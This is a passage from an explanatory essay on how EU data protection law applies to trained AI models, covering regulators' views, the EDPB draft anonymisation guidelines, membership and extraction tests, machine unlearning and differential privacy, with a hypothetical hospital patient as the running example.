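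Not all other German regulators have followed Hamburg. The authority in Baden-Württemberg accepts that the numbers inside an AI system may identify a person, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The law firm VISCHER argued in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the outputs.

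### Rulings and proposals since 2025

The Court of Justice moved in a similar direction in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025, when it held that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on each one's ability to identify people. A hospital's coded patient file, for example, might be anonymous for a research institute that has no way to decode it. The hospital would still have its own duties, including telling patients who will receive their data, because the Court judged that duty from the position of the organisation that collected the data.

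The EDPB applied the ruling in draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and took public comments until 30 October 2026. Data that meets three criteria is anonymous:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of details in the data belongs to only one individual.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect the data with other information about the same individual.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about an individual.

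Data that fails one of these tests needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous. The draft also weakens Hamburg's argument about effort. The EDPB considers most documented re-identification techniques increasingly accessible and cheap enough to run on ordinary hardware, and it expects AI agents to cut the cost further. It also warns developers against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. Legal prohibitions still count in favour of anonymity, unless there is evidence that people ignore them.

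Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million for wrongly calling data anonymous.

Courts in copyright cases have also had to decide whether models store their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, which the models reproduced in response to simple prompts. The same month the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. Neither court was interpreting the GDPR, but the different outcomes suggest that evidence of extraction matters more than general descriptions of how models work.

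EU legislators are revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing identifiers with codes) and streamline the rules for AI training. The campaign group noyb, in *AI*, calls the result a set of "massive loopholes". The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so the definition could change.

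### Comparing the legal test with the technical ones

The draft guidelines use almost the same comparison as differential privacy. To decide whether an inference about a person relies on that person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the released data twice, once from the full dataset and once without the person's records. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge about people in general. In the EDPB's example, someone may conclude that Connor likes green from the statement that green is a popular colour, but that doesn't make the statement personal data about Connor.

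Membership tests with reference models make the same comparison, and Ronaghi and colleagues approximated it by matching patients in the training data with patients outside it. The three kinds of link therefore fit the legal test fairly well:

| Link | When it counts against anonymity | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A reasonable effort produces personal data from the training set | Personal details recovered with prompts an outsider could write |
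| Attribute inference | The conclusion depends on the person's own records | Success on people in the training data minus success on matched controls |
| Membership | Being in the data is revealing, or helps with further inferences | True-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate |

Membership is the type of disclosure whose significance depends most on context. The EDPB gives the example of a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club that lets someone work out that Alex is a member. Membership in training data from a Fabry disease clinic would reveal far more. An outsider might learn nothing new about the author of a public web page from a test showing that a model had trained on it.

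The legal test also looks at each person rather than the average, so a technique can succeed even if it works against only one individual in a large dataset. A membership test with an AUC of 0.505 could therefore defeat a claim of anonymity if it identified 100 patients with certainty. But the attacker must be able to tell which results to trust. In one of the EDPB's examples, an outsider infers employees' salaries and gets one right but can only guess which one, so the technique doesn't count as effective. The broker whose flags are right one time in three falls between certainty and guessing, and the draft gives no cutoff.

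An epsilon can provide much of the evidence if the hospital chooses the right unit of privacy. The draft defines a "record" as all the values known to relate to one individual, so the guarantee needs to cover a whole patient, not just a note or a 256-token chunk. An ε of 0.1 is strong evidence that the model reveals almost nothing from the Fabry patient's notes. An ε of 2 leaves considerable room for dispute, and an ε of 8 proves little without the tighter Gaussian accounting. The opinion doesn't specify an acceptable value. A small ε also doesn't cover what a public model had learned before the hospital fine-tuned it.

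A failed attack is weaker evidence. The EDPB says that passing tests against well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks, and a weak attack can make a model seem safer than it is. Random testing can also miss victims. If an attack extracts nothing about 1,000 randomly chosen patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that it would work on fewer than about 0.3% of patients, but in an archive of 100,000 that could still be about 300 people. Testing the attack on the patients most at risk, such as those with rare diseases or heavily copied notes, would be more informative.

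### What a deletion request reaches

If the woman with Fabry disease asks the hospital to delete her data, it may have to keep her medical file for legal reasons, but it can remove her notes from the training archive. Whether it must also do something about the model depends on which view above is correct. In the Hamburg authority's view, the request can't apply to the model, while under the EDPB's opinion it can if the model isn't anonymous.

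CNIL accepts that people have these rights but says in *AI and GDPR* that they can be hard to exercise over a model. According to the summary in *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, CNIL considers that a developer can't currently find a person among a model's parameters without additional information, although tests and simulated attacks may show whether the model has learned something about that person. The woman may therefore have to give the hospital the same details she wants it to delete.

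The easiest remedy is a filter that blocks replies about her. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so it protects her only while the hospital controls access to the model. The EDPB likewise distinguishes measures that reduce leaks through queries from measures that prevent direct extraction.

Retraining without a patient's notes completely removes the link between those notes and the new model. A paragraph that a doctor pasted into the patient's sister's file would remain in the training data, though, and retraining doesn't change any model or synthetic text that the hospital has already released. Retraining a large model after each request also takes too much computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their answers. With 20 parts, one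 request means retraining one model. But 20 requests from random patients would affect about 13 of the 20 parts, and each model learns from only a twentieth of the data.

Deletion can itself expose a record if an outsider has both versions of the model. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that comparing a classifier before and after deletion sometimes revealed membership better than an ordinary attack on the original. Full retraining partly hides the deleted record, because the loss on every note shifts a little by chance. An update that changes only what the model learned from the Fabry note makes that note stand out.

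### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model to try to make it resemble one trained without the Fabry note. In a common approach, the hospital runs training in reverse on the note, so that the model predicts it worse, while continuing normal training on other notes to preserve the model's abilities.

Developers usually check the result of unlearning with membership tests, but the model's loss on the deleted note should match that of models never trained on it, not simply be high. In the earlier example, models trained without the Fabry note had an average loss of 2.6 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If unlearning pushes the loss to 5, it is 12 standard deviations above that average. A test that flags low losses would classify the note as a non-member, but anyone with reference models would see that something had happened to it.

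Hayes, Shumailov, Triantafillou and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, showed that the usual tests, which apply one cutoff to all records, overstate how well unlearning protects deleted records. Attacks calibrated to each record detected more of those that had supposedly been deleted. Unlearning made some records harder to detect and others easier, and it could weaken the privacy of people who had not asked for deletion.

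Supposedly removed text can also come back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rounding a model's parameters, a routine way to save memory. With unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the content they should have forgotten. After rounding to 4 bits per parameter, they retained 83%. These methods change each parameter only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.37 to 0.36, for example, both values round to 0.4 at the nearest tenth.

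Further training can have a similar effect. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took models that had undergone unlearning and fine-tuned them on small amounts of loosely related public text. General encyclopaedia information about the Harry Potter books was enough to make a model reproduce passages that unlearning was meant to remove. By analogy, if a hospital removed the Fabry note from its model and later fine-tuned the model on textbook descriptions of the disease, some of the note might become recoverable again.

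Unlearning can leave a detectable trace even when the deleted text stays hidden. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell from a model's answers whether it had undergone unlearning. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time when the questions concerned the deleted material. On unrelated questions, it still detected large models easily, but smaller ones were much harder to detect. This shows that an unlearned model differs from one that never saw the material, though it doesn't identify whose data the developer removed.

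These experiments mostly concern whole books or subjects that a model knew well. One discharge note among 100,000 usually leaves a much fainter trace, so there may be little text to recover. The faint trace also makes it harder to verify that unlearning worked, because a weak membership test would give the same result before and after.

### When differential privacy can replace deletion

If the hospital trains with differential privacy, its model is already close to the one it would have got without any one patient's data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines successful removal in nearly the same way. It requires the probability of any model after removal to be within a factor of e^ε of its probability under retraining without the record. A hospital with an ε guarantee for each patient meets that definition without changing its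 model.

For one request and a small ε, the argument is convincing. At ε = 0.1, no test for whether the hospital had retrained without the woman's notes could have an AUC above 0.525. Leaving the model unchanged also means that nobody can compare it with a retrained one. If the hospital later releases a new model trained without her notes, comparing the two can reveal no more about her notes than the first model's ε allows.

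At ε = 2 the AUC limit rises to 0.88, and at ε = 8 it is practically 1. Most language models that stay useful after private training have guarantees in this looser range. The hospital could then no longer argue from the definition and would have to hope that attacks fall well short of the limit.

Many deletion requests also weaken the argument. If 50 patients ask for deletion, the model's distance from one trained without all 50 is governed by ε = 5 rather than 0.1, and the AUC limit is 0.993. With 1,000 requests there is no meaningful limit. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) compares how many deletions a learner can handle while staying accurate on convex problems. With n records and d parameters, the number is roughly n/√d for private training and n/d^(1/4) for a method designed for deletion. For 100,000 records and 10,000 parameters, ignoring constants,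 that is about 1,000 deletions with private training and 10,000 with the method designed for deletion.

Yet the limit for each of the 50 patients, compared with a model trained on everyone else, is still ε = 0.1. An outsider can learn almost nothing from any one patient's notes, however many others have asked for theirs to be removed. The outsider can still learn what the notes had in common, such as a clinic's treatment routine. The EDPB's draft also removes only one individual's records in its comparison, so the argument may hold up better in law against many separate requests than the group formula suggests. It fails if the hospital had no right to use a whole group's notes in the first place, because the relevant comparison is then a model trained without any of them.

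A privacy guarantee for single notes weakens with each additional note about the woman, and even a per-patient guarantee doesn't cover text that doctors copied from her notes into other patients' files.

Even with private training, the hospital also has to delete the notes. If it leaves the notes in the archive and trains a new model every year at ε = 0.1 per patient, the woman's total ε reaches 1 after ten years. Removing her notes from the archive stops the total from growing, even if the hospital doesn't change the existing models.
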